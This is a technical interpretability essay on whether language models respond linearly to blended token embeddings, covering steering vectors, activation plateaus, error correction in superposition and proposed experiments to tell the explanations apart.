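If a model responded linearly to blends in one slot, the most practical benefit would be that researchers could calculate its average behaviour with little compute. To estimate how often the model recommends an interview across applicants with 1,000 different first names, a researcher could put the average of the names' embeddings in the slot and run the model once. If the total variation distance between the output and the true average were at most 0.02, the estimate for any answer would be off by no more than 0.02. A comparison of two groups of names could be off by up to 0.04, which might hide a small bias.

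Tests on pairs of names wouldn't be enough to justify this shortcut. With three components, the output could contain an extra term proportional to w₁w₂w₃, the product of their weights. This term is zero whenever one component is missing, so the shortcut would pass every test on pairs but give wrong results for blends of all three. The researcher should therefore test blends with about as many components as the application needs.

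A linear response would also simplify attribution, which means working out how much each part of a prompt contributed to the output. The slope of the output at one token would give the exact effect of replacing it with any other token in that slot. The effects of different slots still wouldn't necessarily add up, because that would require linearity for whole texts, which the example of the four reviews ruled out for any model that handles negation.

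Interpolating between two prompts would be safe in a limited sense. Every probability for the blend would lie between its values at the endpoints, so a third answer could not appear in the middle, whereas "green" did appear between apples and bananas. If a model refused both prompts with a probability of at least 0.99, it would refuse every blend of them with at least that probability.

A linear response wouldn't show that the mechanism is simple. Two nonlinear neurons can combine to give an exactly linear output, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, and a deep network could have thousands of such cancellations. A linear response to blends of "mist" and "dust" also wouldn't imply a linear response to blends of "lava" and "fridge", or to blends of the same two words in a different prompt.

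A positive result wouldn't show that the model treats the mixing weights as degrees of belief. Untrained networks preserve blends best in their hidden states, even though they have no beliefs.

### What a negative result puts in doubt

If a model's layers collapse blends, a feature at half strength doesn't necessarily have half the effect. In the ramp example, a probe reads 0.3 for "cold" and 0.7 for "hot", but the next layer treats these as 0 and 1. To interpret such readings, a researcher needs to vary the feature's strength step by step and record how the output changes.

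A probe can also find information that the model never uses. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any two features, a probe can read off whether both are present from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Nobody trained the layer to compute these combinations, and later layers need not use them. Even in a model that preserves blends well, a successful probe therefore doesn't by itself show that the model uses the information.

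The result matters more directly for steering, because if the output stays flat and then jumps, doubling the strength of a steering vector may have no effect or may change the output completely. Finlayson and colleagues describe steering as moving a state from one flat region, or basin, to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they moved the state into the basin for refusals only at the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?", and the model then refused to answer this harmless question.

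They also tested whether knowledge of the basins improves steering. They added a vector that changes Llama 3.1 8B's next token from English to Chinese. They compared using a fixed strength for the vector with choosing the strength for each token so that the state landed at the flattest point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows the percentage of most likely next tokens that were Chinese and the percentage that were in another language. The rest, such as punctuation, belonged to no language.

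| Strength of the steering vector | Chinese, Wikipedia | Other language, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Other language, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen from the basins | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, in hindsight | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

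The basin method needed no tuning in almost all cases and beat the tuned fixed strength by about one percentage point on Wikipedia and three on other web text. A well-chosen fixed strength therefore already achieved most of the gain. Ordinary steering can still work when transitions are steep, but the choice of strength matters more.

Linear shortcuts for patching are at greater risk of error. Attribution patching extrapolates from the slope at the starting point. The slope at "lava" is zero, so the method predicts that a change to "fridge" has no effect, when the output actually changes by 1. Averaging the slopes at several points between the two inputs helps only if the points are close enough together. Of five evenly spaced points, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, only one falls on the ramp, where the slope is 10, so the average is 2, twice the true change. Twenty evenly spaced points give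 the right answer here. The safest method is to make the replacement and run the model.

Linear probes and feature directions can still describe how a model handles ordinary text after a negative result. Both work in the layer with the ramp. Finlayson and colleagues even relied on feature directions to find their steering vectors, by subtracting the average state for one language from the average state for another. And if a model's output matches the geometric mixture, the softmax alone could explain the negative result, which would then give no reason to doubt linear methods in the layers before it.

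### Is collapse a form of error correction?

Collapse may be a by-product of something useful. If a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly affects the readings of others. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 50 features are active at full strength, their combined interference with an inactive feature is typically about √50 × 0.016 = 0.11.

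That is small compared with a true value of 1, but if the network stores 100,000 features, the largest false reading would usually be close to 0.5. A layer that set everything below about 0.5 to zero would remove nearly all this noise. Elhage and colleagues' small networks learned a simple version of this, using a negative bias and a ReLU to discard weak signals.

Without a step that corrects them, errors from interference could grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues study networks that compute with features in superposition, where every feature is either on or off. They construct a correction layer that reduces the interference by a large factor, and prove that alternating such layers with computing layers allows a network of width d to emulate a logical circuit roughly d^1.5 wide and many layers deep. The correction layer removes intermediate values because it can't distinguish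 them from interference. If a blend contains 30 per cent fridge, for example, the layer removes a reading of 0.3 for "cold", even if it is a real signal.

The threshold argument explains the collapse of uneven blends better than the collapse of even ones. In Backour's blend of half "blood" with a quarter each of "grass" and "sky", a threshold between 0.25 and 0.5 would leave only red. An even blend of two texts gives both features 0.5, so both survive or both disappear unless their thresholds differ. When a model turns a nearly even blend into one pure answer, the features must also be competing, either in the layers or in the softmax.

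Graded features are a further difficulty, because if a model stores temperature or age as a strength along one direction, rounding that strength to 0 or 1 would destroy information. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may well have such features. If error correction causes collapse, blends that differ only in a graded feature should respond more smoothly than other blends.

### The evidence for error correction

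Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) found that small changes to GPT-2's real activations have little effect on its later computation, which Hänni and colleagues call weak evidence for error correction. The report also found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes in the direction of another real activation than to changes in random directions, but Heimersheim and Mendel later added a note saying they were less confident in that finding.

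Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the flat regions in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward blocks. When they fixed the output of these blocks at its average along the path between two prompts, the regions disappeared. Doing the same to attention changed the regions little. Each further layer made the regions flatter and the jump between them sharper, as repeated correction would. But this doesn't show that the purpose of the flat regions is correction, since a feed-forward block could produce them for other reasons.

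A more specific prediction is that the correction treats feature directions differently from other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this with the rotations towards one and two directions described earlier, and summarised the results in an exponent p. At p = 2, only the overall size of the rotation matters. At higher values, an even combination of two equally effective directions has to go further than either one alone, by a factor of about

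2^(1/2 − 1/p)

A network can favour more directions than it has dimensions only if the exponent p is above 2. At p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic function, which can single out only as many directions as there are dimensions.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Median p |
|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.30 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.16 |
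| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Directions with the most variance | 1.97 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many candidate features. The values for likely features are consistently above 2, and the result for contrasting prompts holds in five other models. But the extra distance at p = 2.3 is 5 per cent, which is small compared with the 41 per cent required by separate hard thresholds, as in the ramp example.

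Imprecise feature directions could explain part of the gap. In a small network trained to remove noise, where the true features are known, the exponent p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones. The exponent rose with the number of features per neuron, which fits the idea that crowding makes correction more necessary.

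Even so, a vector with fewer dimensions than there are features does not prove that a network computes in superposition. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms are consistent with such a vector, and that trained networks need not use the mechanisms in the theoretical constructions.

### Blends as unfamiliar inputs

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve superposition or noise. They attribute collapse to pretraining, which rewards a model for keeping different tokens apart. When the model receives a blend, it treats it as the nearest real token because it has never learned to do anything else. On this view, collapse is an accident of the training data and has no function.

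Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider the related possibility that ordinary activations occupy a small part of the available space, and that the layers pull any nearby state back towards it without treating individual features separately. Finlayson and colleagues report behaviour of this kind. At many layers, artificial states with realistic statistics shrank in length while real ones grew. After several layers, the artificial states grew almost as fast as real ones, as if the network had moved them to a more ordinary region.

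An experiment with artificial activations in GPT-2 also counts against a purely feature-by-feature correction. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built activations from sparse-autoencoder features and found that these lacked the flat regions that surround real activations. If the network corrected each feature separately, an activation built from the right features should have a flat region too. This evidence isn't decisive, because the autoencoder may not have found the right features.

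Both explanations are consistent with the main findings. Training creates crowded features and makes real tokens familiar, and either effect could cause collapse. Larger models could have sharper transitions because they correct errors better or because they distinguish tokens better.

### An experiment to separate the two

Researchers would have to vary crowding and familiarity independently to separate the explanations. They could train small transformers of equal width on artificial languages with known features, some with fewer features than dimensions and some with many more. Half of the models would be trained only on ordinary tokens. The other half would also be trained on blends in one slot, with the arithmetic mixture of the correct next-token distributions as the target.

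| Training | If collapse is error correction | If blends are merely unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Few features, no blends | Little collapse | Collapse |
| Many features, no blends | Collapse | Collapse |
| Few features, with blends | Little collapse | Little collapse |
| Many features, with blends | Collapse remains, or ordinary predictions get worse | Little collapse, at no cost |

The explanations differ in the top and bottom rows. The researchers would need to measure the loss on ordinary text and how well each model recovers from random noise in its hidden states, as well as the distance from the arithmetic mixture. They should also rescale the blended vectors to normal length. Otherwise, a model could detect blends by their short vectors and turn off its error correction only for them, which would look like the result in the bottom right.

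Training on blends is practical. Peng and colleagues tried a version of their method that averages groups of input tokens but still predicts a single next token, although each group contains consecutive tokens rather than alternatives for one position.

A version that needs less training could start from a pretrained model. One copy would receive extra training on single-slot blends, with averages of the original model's separate outputs as targets, and another would receive the same amount of extra training on ordinary text. If the first copy learned to respond linearly to new pairs of tokens without getting worse at predicting ordinary text or resisting noise, collapse would seem to result from the lack of blends in the original training data. If it could do so only by predicting ordinary text less well, the suppression of weak signals was probably useful. A large model might have enough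 spare capacity to learn the linear response without getting worse, even if suppression was useful, so the small models with known features would still give the clearer answer.
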